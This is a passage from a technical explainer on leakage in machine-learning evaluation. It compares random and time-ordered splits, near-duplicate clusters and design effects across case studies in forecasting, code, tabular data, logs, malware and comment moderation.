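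Discarding the questions that span the cut-off removes a lot of data. The questions collected by Halawi and colleagues took 42 days on average to resolve. If questions open at a steady rate, the rule removes about as many as open in 42 days. It also removes long questions more often than short ones, because a question that stays open for a year is much more likely to span any given date. *Forecast-Dojo* has 1,338 training events and 230 evaluation events. Its evaluation period is only three months long, so none of its evaluation events can last longer than that.

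*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used a looser rule. Each question was given a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close, and every test forecast had to come after the last training question had resolved. This satisfies the condition about outcomes and discards fewer questions. However, a test question may have opened before the cut-off, alongside siblings that resolved early enough to be in the training set. The siblings' answers were public by the time of the test forecast, so training on them leaks no future information, but the model can still score well by recognising a near-duplicate.

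Another way is to split the questions by the date they resolved and leave a gap between the training and test sets. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, had a model generate pairs of forecasts and learn from whichever came closer to the truth. Their 9,800 training questions resolved between 1 July and 15 December 2024, and their 2,300 test questions resolved from 25 December onwards. Splitting by resolution date keeps all the questions that one event settles in the same set. One test question asked whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would attend the presidential inauguration. Similar questions about other guests would resolve on the same day, even if people had written them months apart.

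The ten-day gap was slightly too short, though. The team gathered news for each question 14 days before it resolved, so a forecast for a question that resolved on 25 December used information from 11 December. The training set included outcomes from up to four days later. This affects only test questions that resolved in the first four days of the test period, and a 14-day gap would have avoided the problem.

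Outcomes that take longer to resolve need a longer gap between the training and test periods. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, predicted whether announced company mergers would go through, and split the deals by announcement date, with the test period starting in February 2025. They report that the median deal for an American public company takes 175 days to complete. At that pace, a deal announced in mid-January 2025 closes in July, five months into the test period, so splitting by announcement date alone can leave outcomes from the test period in the training data. They argue that outcomes depend mostly on the individual deal, which would limit the harm, but a change in how regulators treat mergers would affect many deals at once.

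Even with a careful split, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. A dataset of resolved questions collected in 2024 can include this question only if the answer is already yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they built the dataset.

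### Validation data

Developers use a validation set to choose settings, decide when to stop training and set thresholds. If they draw it at random from the training period, it will contain many near-duplicates of training examples, and they will tend to choose settings that favour memorisation. The usual solution is to apply the time-ordered split twice, giving the order training, gap, validation, gap, test.

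Varshavskiy and colleagues set aside the last tenth of their training data to decide when to stop training, and leave another 168-hour gap before that tenth. Kvist and colleagues apply their cut-off rule a second time within the training period.

A time-ordered split puts the most recent data before the test period into validation, where the model can't learn from it. Jajal and colleagues used the validation deals to choose settings, then retrained on all 1,244 training and validation deals before the final test. The extra data probably helped, since their main error measure rose from 0.151 to 0.177 when they trained on only half of those deals.

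*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* proposes putting the validation set before the training data instead, so that training can continue right up to the test period. On this view, the validation data should be about as far in time from the training data as the test data are. This improved results by 2.18% on average over the usual order. Choosing the validation set at random improved them by 2.17%, but the results were less stable. For clustered data, the reversed order has another advantage over random validation, because it is just as good as the usual order at keeping short-lived siblings on the same side of the split.

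### Preprocessing and errors at the boundary

Information can also cross the cut-off during preprocessing. Anything calculated from the data, such as an average for filling in missing values or a list of common words, should come from the training set alone and be applied unchanged to the test set. Searching for near-duplicates is an exception, because it has to compare the two sets. This does no harm, since the result decides only which set an example goes in.

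*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) describes several errors that can spoil a time-ordered split. The paper reviews datasets for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. It covers 18 earlier studies, most of them surveys, which together include 83 datasets.

Splitting overlapping windows by date is one such error. Models of sensor data usually take windows of consecutive readings as input, and each window starts shortly after the previous one. If a window has 60 readings and moves forward by one reading at a time, neighbouring windows share 59 readings. A split by date then puts almost the same window in both the training and test sets. Developers can avoid this by splitting the original series before making the windows, or by leaving a gap as long as a window between the two sets.

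Global normalisation means rescaling the data with values calculated from the whole series. Suppose the pressure in a pipe peaks at 60 units during the training period, but an attack in the test period pushes it to 90. If the developer divides every reading by the overall maximum, the training readings peak at 0.67, and the scale depends on an attack that hasn't happened yet. If the developer divides by the training maximum instead, the attack reading becomes 1.5, which is the value a system in use would compute.

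The third error is using the test answers to choose the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. A developer does this by trying many thresholds on the test data and reporting the best result. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on validation data and fixing it before the final test. Of the 18 studies, seven dealt fully with how to partition the data, three with overlapping windows and two with thresholds.

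Software can enforce some of these rules. Varshavskiy and colleagues calculate all thresholds once from the training data and store them in a file, and their program rejects a file from a different split. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their online course activity, removes everything after the cut-off from each data source before combining the sources. The removal comes first because once a program has averaged a student's marks over the whole year, the later marks can't be taken out. The program also records the latest date that went into each group of inputs and stops if that date is after the cut-off.

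### Several cut-offs instead of one

A test score from a single period may depend heavily on what happened in that period. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three successive periods between May 2025 and June 2026. Over all three periods, GLM-5.3 scored 52.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, ahead of Claude-Fable-5 with 48.0 and GPT-5.6 with 45.5. In the last period the order was reversed: GPT-5.6 scored 38.6, Claude-Fable-5 36.2 and GLM-5.3 28.1. A simple rule based on recent price trends scored about 42 in each period. Some of the decline in the models' scores may be due to what they had already seen in pretraining, but a test on any one of these periods would have been misleading.

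With rolling cut-offs, a developer repeats the procedure at several dates. The first model might train on January to March and be tested on April, and the second might train on January to April and be tested on May. If the deployed model will train only on the latest three months, the developer should drop January when adding April. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) uses a series of training and validation sets like this for four public policy problems, and measures accuracy and fairness separately for each period.

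The results show both the average score and how much it varies over time, but they are not fully independent because the training sets overlap. *TabReD* (2024), a study of benchmarks for tabular data, compared three successive time-ordered splits with three random splits of the same size, training each model from 15 random starting points. Scores generally varied more on the time-ordered test sets. Establishing a small difference between two models therefore takes more repetitions under a time-ordered split.

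Each cut-off needs its own gap, which can be a serious limitation when labels take a long time to arrive. The stock forecasts extend up to 126 trading days ahead. The last forecasts in the first test period date from September 2025, but some of their outcomes were not known until about April 2026, after the second period's forecasts had ended. Guo and colleagues trained only on outcomes from before 2024, so this didn't affect them. Adding the first period to the training data before testing on the second would require leaving out every forecast whose outcome arrived after the second period began.

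After testing, the developer can retrain on all the data, including the test period, before deploying the model. The final model then benefits from recent data, but the test scores evaluate the training procedure rather than that exact model.

### How certain the score is

Keeping clusters together makes the test score less precise than it would be with the same number of independent examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples in 200 clusters of five, and 200 examples go into the test set. Those examples come from about 134 different clusters under a random split, but make up roughly 40 whole clusters under a time-ordered split if clusters are short-lived. A model that gets one member of a cluster right will probably get the other four right too, so those four add little information.

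Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of m examples each, it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two members of the same cluster. It is 0 if success on one says nothing about success on the other, and 1 if the model always gets both right or both wrong. Dividing the number of examples by D gives the effective sample size. With 200 examples, clusters of five and a correlation of 0.8, D is 4.2, so the test set carries as much information as about 48 independent examples.

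For a model with 80% accuracy, the usual formula for 200 independent examples gives a 95% margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. With the design effect, the margin is 11.4 points.

When clusters differ in size, the average size is too small a value for m. A better value is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of examples, which gives more weight to large clusters. If one cluster has 161 of the 200 examples and each of the other 39 is unrelated to any other example, the average cluster size is still five, but m is about 130. With the same correlation as before, the effective sample size is about two.

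Averaging results within each cluster and then across clusters limits the influence of large clusters. Halawi and colleagues do this with multiple forecasts on the same question, and Jajal and colleagues with multiple forecasts on the same merger. *Forecast-Dojo* instead limits the number of forecasts per event to roughly the square root of the number of days available, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. However, averaging by cluster gives every cluster equal weight. If users really do send one template thousands of times, a filter's performance on that template should count for more.

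Resampling by cluster gives a margin of error without estimating ρ. From a test set of 40 clusters, a program draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score on all the examples in the clusters it drew, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. To compare two models, the program uses the same draws for both and records the difference in score each time. With only a handful of clusters, the interval tends to be too narrow. It also reflects only the clusters in that test period, not how the score would change in another period.

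Many published confidence intervals ignore clustering. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that their standard errors assume independent questions and are probably too small. Turtel and colleagues report that their best model beat o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, by 0.011 in Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) on 1,265 questions. The difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. If the questions came in pairs, and the difference between the two models had a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, the design effect would be 1.8 and the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

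Kvist and colleagues avoid this by counting users rather than events as the unit of evidence, because one user's actions resemble each other. They rank models only on parts of the benchmark with at least 1,000 users, where the margin of error is 0.012 to 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

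## How much scores fall when the split follows time

Switching from a random to a time-ordered split lowers the model's score by about a third in one malware dataset, but in other datasets it barely changes the score and sometimes raises it. Gurov made the most detailed measurements, changing the split of the code-line data in several steps and scoring the model after each one.

### Lines of code

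For this comparison, Gurov used a model that ranks lines by how soon they are likely to be removed. Gurov counted a line as removed if it was deleted with its whole file or in a commit that deleted more than twenty lines of that file. The model was scored by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that it puts in the right order. As with AUC, a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

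| How Gurov separated training and test lines | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By removal, keeping lines that disappeared together on one side | 0.77 |
| By the commit that added them | about 0.75 |
| By directory | about 0.75 |
| By time, training on earlier lines | 0.72 |

The file, commit and directory splits each divided the lines from one half-year in half. For the time split, the model trained on lines written before that half-year and ranked the lines written during it.

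Concordance falls by 0.11 from the first row to the last. Chance is 0.5, so the model's apparent skill falls by a third, from 0.33 above chance to 0.22. Keeping each commit's lines together, with dates still mixed, accounts for about 0.08 of the drop.

Lines added in one commit are often deleted together, so either event could define the cluster. Keeping lines that were deleted together on one side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77. Splitting by the commit that added them lowered it further, even though lines from one removal could still land on both sides. An early draft of the paper had attributed the leak to shared removals, because the 100 largest accounted for 44% of the lines from one test half-year that developers deleted within a year.

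A difference of 0.02 is weak evidence on its own, but there is also good reason to expect the commit to matter more, because the model's inputs describe it. Suppose a commit adds 400 lines in eight files for a feature that the team drops two months later. All 400 lines share an author, a commit size and many other input values. If four of the files are in the training set, the model can learn that lines with exactly these values disappear after two months, and apply this to the other four files. A model in use could not do this, because on the day of the commit nobody knows what will happen to any of its lines.

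The AUC of 0.92 from Gurov's first classifier came largely from the same source. It looked suspicious because nothing in Gurov's other models could explain such accurate predictions. A later model, tested on data from after its training period, had an AUC of 0.65 for predicting deletion within a year. The first classifier predicted only ninety days ahead, so the difference between the two AUCs only roughly measures the inflation.

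A model can also raise its concordance over all lines by identifying which projects delete a lot of code. Gurov therefore also calculated concordance using only pairs of lines from the same project. It was 0.71 under the file split and 0.61 under the time-ordered split, so the margin over chance (0.5) fell by about half. Comparing lines within projects gives a fairer picture of the model's ability, but it doesn't prevent leakage between the training and test sets.

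With the same features and splits, scores fell less when the model predicted local revision, meaning that someone deletes or rewrites a line in an edit affecting at most twenty lines of the file. Concordance fell by about 0.06 over all lines and 0.05 within projects. A likely reason is that lines from one commit have the same outcome less often when the event is a small edit. Gurov reports that a commit's lines are deleted together two thirds of the time but gives no matching figure for revisions.

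Scores also depend on the test period. Gurov tested the models forward in time from five cut-offs between July 2022 and July 2024, and concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, with an average of 0.63. The table shows the highest of the five, 0.72, which is the right figure to compare with 0.83 because both come from the same half-year. Comparing the average with 0.83 would suggest a fall of 0.20, but nearly half of that would be due to harder test periods.

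Time-ordered tests seem to be rare in this field. Gurov reviewed 22 published studies of how long pieces of code last. Three built predictive models, and none of the three tested its model on later data.

### Planted copies in 2,047 datasets

The code-line results come from a single collection of projects. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured leakage in 2,047 public tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows.

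In one experiment, Roth added copies of test rows to the training data and measured how much AUC rose. Every model went through five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five random parts and tests the model on each part after training on the other four. Roth did this once normally and once with the added copies, at duplication rates of 5%, 10% and 30%. Everything else stayed the same, so the copies caused the difference in AUC.

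Roth reports the results mainly as d_z, the average inflation in AUC across datasets divided by its standard deviation. A high d_z means the inflation is large compared with how much it varies between datasets, but d_z does not give the size of the inflation in AUC points.

| Model | 5% copies | 10% copies | 30% copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
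| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The order follows how easily each model can memorise single examples. Naive Bayes and logistic regression fit a few broad trends, so one extra row hardly changes them. A decision tree with no size limit can keep splitting the data until it predicts every training row correctly. K-nearest neighbours stores the training rows and predicts from the most similar ones, and the closest match for a copied test row is its copy. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a different sample of rows, which dilutes the effect of any one row. XGBoost also combines many trees, but its default settings limit their depth and penalise extreme predictions.

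The order is the same at 10% and 30%, but at 5% k-nearest neighbours is slightly ahead of the decision tree. Only logistic regression and random forest ran on all 2,047 datasets. Naive Bayes and XGBoost ran on 989, and d_z depends on which datasets are included, so small differences between models may not mean much. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between logistic regression and random forest, and the forest's d_z is about twice as high at every rate. Roth expects the scores of neural networks without regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) to be inflated at least as much as those of random forests, but did not test any.

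At 10% copies, AUC was inflated by 0.013 to 0.026 for the more flexible models. Roth found a larger effect, 0.040, from the mistake of trying ten versions of a model and reporting the one with the best test score. But the effect of copies grows with their number, which is only partly visible in d_z. When the share of copies rose sixfold, from 5% to 30%, the gap in AUC inflation between logistic regression and the decision tree grew almost sixfold, from 0.011 to 0.064.

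Even 30% is a low rate for heavily clustered data. With clusters of five, a random split gives nearly every test example a near-duplicate in training. But a planted copy with its label is easier to exploit than a real near-duplicate, whose details and label may differ.

Another of Roth's experiments suggests that inexact copies can leak as much as exact ones. When one outcome is rare, developers often add examples of it by repeating existing rows or by using SMOTE, which creates new rows by blending similar ones. If they do this before splitting the data, related rows can end up on both sides. On 777 datasets, d_z was 0.56 for repeated rows and 0.55 for blended ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether these extra rows crossed the split. It describes them as added before splitting, but elsewhere classes them as leakage that stays on one side.

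The extra rows inflated AUC by an average of 0.247 in datasets of 50 rows, but only 0.069 in datasets of 2,000. According to Roth, a model with plenty of other data learns the general pattern anyway and gains less from the copies.

### Dated datasets with a control for training size

Roth's experiments with copies all used random splits, so they can't show what a time-ordered split would change. To test that, Roth searched 1,853 datasets for columns with time-related names and found them in 129. Only 14 of these datasets had real timestamps and came from outside finance. Another 92 recorded currency prices, and Roth used them as a control, reasoning that past prices are almost no help in predicting future ones in an efficient market. In the remaining 23, the column name was misleading. For example, a column of hours worked per week contains a duration, not a date.

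The time-ordered test used rolling cut-offs, with a training set that grew each round. The early rounds had much less training data than a random split would give them, so a lower score could reflect the smaller training sets rather than the time ordering.

Roth dealt with this by running the same procedure on shuffled rows, with the same number of training and test rows in each round as in the time-ordered version. Subtracting the time-ordered AUC from the shuffled AUC gives the effect of the order.

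| Datasets | Number | Mean fall in AUC when rows are in time order | Share of datasets with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real timestamps, outside finance | 14 | 0.023 | 57% |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 (a slight rise) | 42% |
| Misleading column names | 23 | 0.002 | not given |

The two control groups showed almost no effect, as expected, which suggests that the method itself does not cause scores to fall. The evidence from the 14 real datasets is weaker than the average fall of 0.023 suggests, because the score fell in only eight of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the 14 would fall about 40% of the time.

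A few datasets account for much of the average. The largest fall was in credit card fraud data, where the AUC dropped by 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but by only 0.013 on the full 284,000. If Roth's average includes the figure for the sample, using the full-data figure instead would reduce the average to about 0.015. Scores fell by 0.03 on both the electricity price data and the drug directory, and by 0.02 on the road safety data.

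This experiment measures the effect of time order, not only the effect of near-duplicates, because a random split also lets a model train on data from the same period as the test set. Roth attributes the falls in scores mainly to drift (change in the data over time) and did not count near-duplicates in the 14 datasets. The code-line study does isolate the effect of clusters, because its split by commit leaves the dates mixed.

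Roth also tried one grouped split, on data about clicks on online adverts. Keeping all the records of each advert on the same side of the split lowered the AUC by 0.01. Roth could not test this more widely because most public datasets have had their identifier columns removed.

### Cascades of posts, papers and products

The results vary even more in *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark for predicting how large a cascade will grow. A cascade is the spread of one item from person to person, such as a post and all its reposts. The benchmark covers hashtags on Twitter, posts on the Chinese network Weibo, citations of physics papers, and product promotions on the shopping site Taobao. Peng and colleagues tested seven models on each dataset. They scored the models by mean squared logarithmic error, which depends on how far off a prediction is in proportion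 to the true count, so lower is better.

On the physics papers, all seven models did worse under the time-ordered split than under the random one. CasFlow's error rose by 151%, from 1.06 to 2.66, and it dropped from first place to fifth. VNOIP was the least affected, with its error rising by 38%, from 1.74 to 2.40. CasTemp, which Peng and colleagues designed themselves, moved from a very close second to first.

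The other three datasets show no such pattern. The random split gave a lower error than the time-ordered split for three of the seven models on Weibo, three on the product promotions and one on Twitter. Across all four datasets, it gave a lower error in 14 of 28 comparisons.

Even the large rise on the physics papers is hard to attribute to leakage, because the prediction task differs between the two splits. Under the random split, a model was given the start of each cascade and predicted its growth over a fixed period afterwards. Under the time-ordered split, it was given what happened to every active cascade during one calendar window (five years for the physics papers) and predicted growth in the next window. The second task includes older papers, whose citations may be harder or easier to predict than those of new papers.

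Overlap between training and test data doesn't explain the rise either. Peng and colleagues measured how many people appeared in both. For the physics papers, this overlap was 7% under the random split and 17.5% under the time-ordered split, which had the worse scores. The time-ordered split also kept the same cascades in training and test, at different stages of their growth.

A third split used the same calendar windows, but no person appeared in both the training and test sets. The error on the physics papers went down for six of the seven models, although removing a source of leakage should, if anything, make the test harder. Excluding those people must also have changed the examples in the data enough to hide any effect of the leak. A comparison of splits is much easier to interpret when the test examples and the prediction task stay the same, as they nearly did in Gurov's comparison.

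### Monsters published in batches

Scores for predictions about Pathfinder's monsters seem likely to fall a lot when the split follows time, since designers base new monsters on old ones and publish them in batches. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* warns that a random split would make the scores too optimistic for this reason. But the thesis reports scores only for time-ordered splits, so it is unknown how much a random split would inflate them.

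Those scores do show how much results can vary from one batch to the next. The task was to predict a monster's level, a whole number from −1 to 21, from 32 features such as strength and speed. The thesis divided 2,637 monsters into successive batches by publication date, with at least 100 in each, and kept monsters published on the same day together. It then trained each model on all the earlier batches and tested it on the next one, 13 times in all.

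A random forest got 75% of the levels exactly right on average, but its accuracy varied by group. Accuracy was lowest for the first two groups, at 59% and 57%, partly because little training data existed at that point, but it still ranged from 63% to 88% for later groups. On data like these, the choice of test group could easily change the measured difference between a random split and a single time-ordered test by ten points or more.

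### Earlier results on logs and malware

Researchers in computer security and software maintenance had compared random and time-ordered splits some years before. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software*, Wijesinghe and Hemmati (2023) compared the two for models that search a program's logs for signs of failure. They used the same amount of training data for both splits. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

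One of their datasets was a public collection of 11 million log lines from a file storage system, HDFS. All the models scored lower on it under the time-ordered split, but the best one, LogBERT, fell only from 87.5% to 85.5%. The other dataset had about 170,000 lines from a company's own software. LogBERT's score fell sharply on that dataset, while the scores of two other models rose, LogAnomaly's from 70.3% to 77.2% and DeepLog's by even more.

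The fall on the HDFS logs may have been so small because their 11 million lines come from just 53 templates and cover 39 hours. If most templates appear throughout that period, a time-ordered split leaves near-duplicates on both sides, just as a random split does. The rise on the company's logs is harder to explain. Wijesinghe and Hemmati suggest that the early data contained enough information to train the models, but that would explain a stable score, not a higher one. A simpler explanation may be that the two splits used different test sets.

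Scores fell much further in malware classification. *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues, 2022) presents data on 48,976 malicious files from ten families, most of them collected between 2017 and 2019. The task was to name each file's family. A model that used only static features, which describe a file without running it, had an accuracy well above 95% under a random split. When it was trained on files from before August 2019 and tested on later ones, it reached at most about 63%.

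Most of the errors came from two families, Emotet and Qakbot. The model recognised only 2% of the later files from Emotet, the largest family, and 36% of those from Qakbot. Bošanský and colleagues attribute this to drift, because the static features of both families had changed a lot. Near-duplicates could also have raised the score under the random split, since malware authors often release many slightly altered copies of a file. The researchers didn't measure how much of the fall each cause explains.

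A second model also used records of what each file did when it ran, such as which other files it opened. Its accuracy under the time-ordered split was 94.5%. The paper gives no random-split score for this model, but its accuracy on its own training data was 99.5%, so the fall was probably no more than about five points. The size of the fall can therefore depend heavily on the inputs. A malware author can easily change a file's appearance, but the program still has to do its job, so a model that uses behaviour loses less accuracy when the appearance changes.

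### What makes the fall large

A simple formula helps to predict how far accuracy will fall when a time-ordered split separates near-duplicates. Let s be the share of test examples that have a sibling in the training set. Let a₁ be the model's accuracy on those examples and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is then a₀ + s(a₁ − a₀). A time-ordered split lowers s, so the accuracy falls by

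(s_random − s_time) × (a₁ − a₀).

This assumes that nothing else changes between the two splits, so it leaves out drift, differences in training set size and harder test periods. It also assumes that examples from clusters are no easier or harder than others once their near-duplicates are removed from the training set.

The first row of the table shows the result for a hypothetical dataset in which half of the examples belong to clusters of five near-duplicates and the rest have no near-duplicates. Each cluster spans seven days, the test window is 90 days long, and the random split puts 80% of the data in training. The model is right on 95% of the test examples that have a near-duplicate in training and on 70% of the others. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions.

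| Dataset | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, time-ordered split | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 82.5% | 70.5% | 12.0 |
| Only 10% of examples are in clusters | 72.5% | 70.1% | 2.4 |
| Clusters of two instead of five | 80.0% | 70.5% | 9.5 |
| Clusters last 60 days | 82.5% | 74.2% | 8.3 |
| Siblings raise accuracy only to 75% | 72.5% | 70.1% | 2.4 |

The share of examples that belong to clusters affects score inflation more than the size of each cluster does. When a random split puts 80% of the data in training, a test example from a pair has an 80% chance of having its sibling there, and one from a cluster of three has a 96% chance of having at least one sibling there. Larger clusters can barely raise that chance, but they may still increase inflation by giving the model more siblings to learn from. Roth tested the effect of the share directly by planting copies, and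 inflation rose with the share for all six types of model. No study covered here varied cluster size while holding the share constant, so the effect of size is an inference.

Flexible models that can memorise single examples have a larger a₁ − a₀. Roth's comparison of six model types tests this directly, although it covers only tabular data and includes no neural networks.

Recognising a near-duplicate helps only if both examples have the same label. If one member of a cluster is labelled "harmful" and another "harmless", memorising the first can mislead the model about the second. None of these studies tested this directly. The closest evidence is that Gurov's scores fell by 0.11 for removal, where lines from one commit often have the same outcome, and by 0.06 for local revision. Removal and local revision also differ in other ways, so this supports the idea but doesn't settle it.

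Scores fall more under a time-ordered split when clusters have short lifespans, because the split removes more of the leak. Lifespan does not affect accuracy under a random split. In the example, increasing the lifespan from 7 to 60 days reduces the fall from 12 points to 8.3, because some near-duplicates still end up on both sides of the cut-off. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of the studies measured lifespans and compared them with the fall. The small fall on the HDFS logs would be consistent with this effect if their templates recur throughout the 39 hours.

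A small fall in scores can mean either that the random split leaked little or that the time-ordered split still leaks. Searching the training set for near-duplicates of the test examples can show which explanation is right.

### The measurements side by side

The drops in score listed below are in different units, and only those that share a metric can be compared directly. For the cascades, a higher number is worse.

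| Study and data | Splits compared | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurov, removal of code lines | By file, then by time | Concordance | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| The same, within projects | By file, then by time | Concordance | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Roth, 14 dated datasets | Shuffled, then in time order | AUC | – | 0.023 lower on average |
| Roth, 92 currency datasets | Shuffled, then in time order | AUC | – | 0.006 higher on average |
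| Peng and colleagues, physics papers, CasFlow | Random, then by time | Log error | 1.06 | 2.66 |
| The same, Twitter hashtags, CasFlow | Random, then by time | Log error | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Wijesinghe and Hemmati, HDFS logs, LogBERT | Random, then by time | F1 | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| The same, company logs, LogAnomaly | Random, then by time | F1 | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Bošanský and colleagues, malware, static features | Random, then by time | Accuracy | above 95% | about 63% |

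## Working out why the score fell

A fall like the malware classifier's is hard to interpret, because a time-ordered split can lower a score for several reasons:

- The training set no longer contains siblings of the test examples.
- The data drift. Attackers change their methods, or people start writing about new subjects, and what the model learned earlier applies less well.
- The model trains on fewer examples, or on older ones.
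- The test period has a different mix of classes. Some metrics fall when attacks become rarer, for example, even if the model is as good as before at telling attacks from harmless inputs.

The drop is due to duplicate leakage only if it happened because test examples no longer have near-duplicates in the training set. In that case, the random split overstated the model's ability from the start. If the data has drifted, the model needs more frequent retraining, and if the training set is too small, it needs more data. If only the class mix has changed, the model may not need any changes.

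### A two-by-two comparison

The most direct way to separate the effect of near-duplicates from the effect of time is to score the model under random and time-ordered splits, each with and without keeping clusters whole. The accuracies in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Clusters can be divided | Clusters kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Time-ordered split | 0.76 | 0.75 |

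Keeping clusters whole under the random split lowers accuracy by 12 points. The dates are still mixed, so the whole drop comes from no longer having siblings of test examples in the training set. Switching from this split to a time-ordered split that also keeps clusters whole lowers accuracy by another five points, because of drift or something else that changes with time. The plain time-ordered split scores one point higher than the version with whole clusters, because clusters that continue past the cut-off still put siblings in both the training and test sets.

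A developer with only the left-hand column would see a 16-point fall but couldn't tell that 11 of those points come from siblings and 5 from time. If the developer blamed drift for the whole fall and began retraining every week, accuracy could rise by about 5 points at most.

A one-point difference could also be chance. Repeating the random splits with different draws shows how much the scores vary.

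The comparison works only if little else differs between the four splits. The training sets should be the same size, which usually means discarding examples at random from the larger ones, much as Roth matched sizes in the experiment on dated datasets. Training once on half the data also helps. If that hardly changes the score, a small difference in training size can't explain a large fall.

### One test set for every model

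A random test set covers the whole period, while a time-ordered one covers only the end, so the time-ordered set may be harder. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) avoided this problem in *No Time Like the Present* by scoring two models on the same test set.

The researchers used 256,173 reader comments sent to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The models had to predict which comments the moderators had rejected. There were only 16,850 of these, so the researchers discarded accepted comments at random until the two classes were equal in size. The test comments came from the last eight months. One model trained on comments from before those months, and the other on an equally large random sample from the whole period, excluding the test comments.

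The model trained on the whole period had an F1 of 0.632, and the one trained on earlier comments had 0.590. Both models had the same training size and test set, so the difference of 0.042 comes from the dates of the training data. Either siblings or drift could still explain it, because a sample from the whole period can contain siblings of the test comments as well as new vocabulary.

| Test month | F1, trained on whole period | F1, trained on earlier comments | Difference |
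|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

These monthly results suggest that drift was the larger cause. The difference averaged 0.036 up to February and 0.097 from March, when the COVID-19 pandemic came to dominate the news. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. Siblings alone should produce a fairly steady difference, because the sample from the whole period could contain siblings of test comments from any month. Unless comments about the pandemic were also unusually repetitive, siblings probably account for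 no more than the earlier 0.036.

Both models scored lower in later months, even the one trained on comments from the test period. Comparing a single model's scores in November and June would therefore have mixed the effect of ageing training data with the effect of harder test months.

In another experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, cut each to 5,007 comments, and trained a model on each block. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when they tested a model on later blocks, but only slightly or not at all when they tested it on earlier ones. Both directions separate short-lived siblings equally well, so if separating siblings had been an important cause of the drop, F1 should have fallen in both.

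Testing backwards in time is therefore an easy check to run on other datasets. If the score holds up when the model is tested on earlier data, a large sibling leak is unlikely. If the score falls in both directions, the result is harder to interpret, because drift can also make older data difficult for a model trained on newer data.

Justen and colleagues did not look for near-duplicates or keep comments on the same article together. They could have completed the two-by-two comparison by training two more models, one on each existing training set with every sibling of a test comment removed. They would also have needed to cut all four training sets to the same size and test every model on the same examples.

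### When the class mix changes

In *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017) used 38,129 publicly disclosed security flaws from 2009 to 2015 to predict which would have a published exploit, meaning code that attacks the flaw. Their model's F1 was 0.693 under a random split, but 0.394 when they trained on flaws disclosed before 2015 and tested on those from 2015. The two test sets were about the same size, but 16.7% of the flaws in the random test set had an exploit, compared with 9.3% in the 2015 test set.

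F1 tends to fall when positives become rarer, because there are fewer positives to catch and slightly more negatives to flag by mistake. Under the random split, the model caught 65.1% of the exploited flaws and wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the others. If it had kept both rates on a test set with 9.3% positives, its F1 would have been 0.62. By this calculation, the change in class mix explains about 0.07 of the 0.30 fall.

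Bullough and colleagues also conclude that the class mix explains less than half of the fall. They resampled their data to vary the share of positives and found an F1 of 0.843 with 50% positives, 0.694 with 17% and 0.442 with 3%.

Accuracy barely reflected the fall, dropping only from 90.4% under the random split to 90.2% under the time-ordered one. But always predicting "no exploit" would have been 83.3% accurate on the random test set and 90.7% accurate on the later one, so the model went from about 7 points better than this baseline to about 0.5 points worse.

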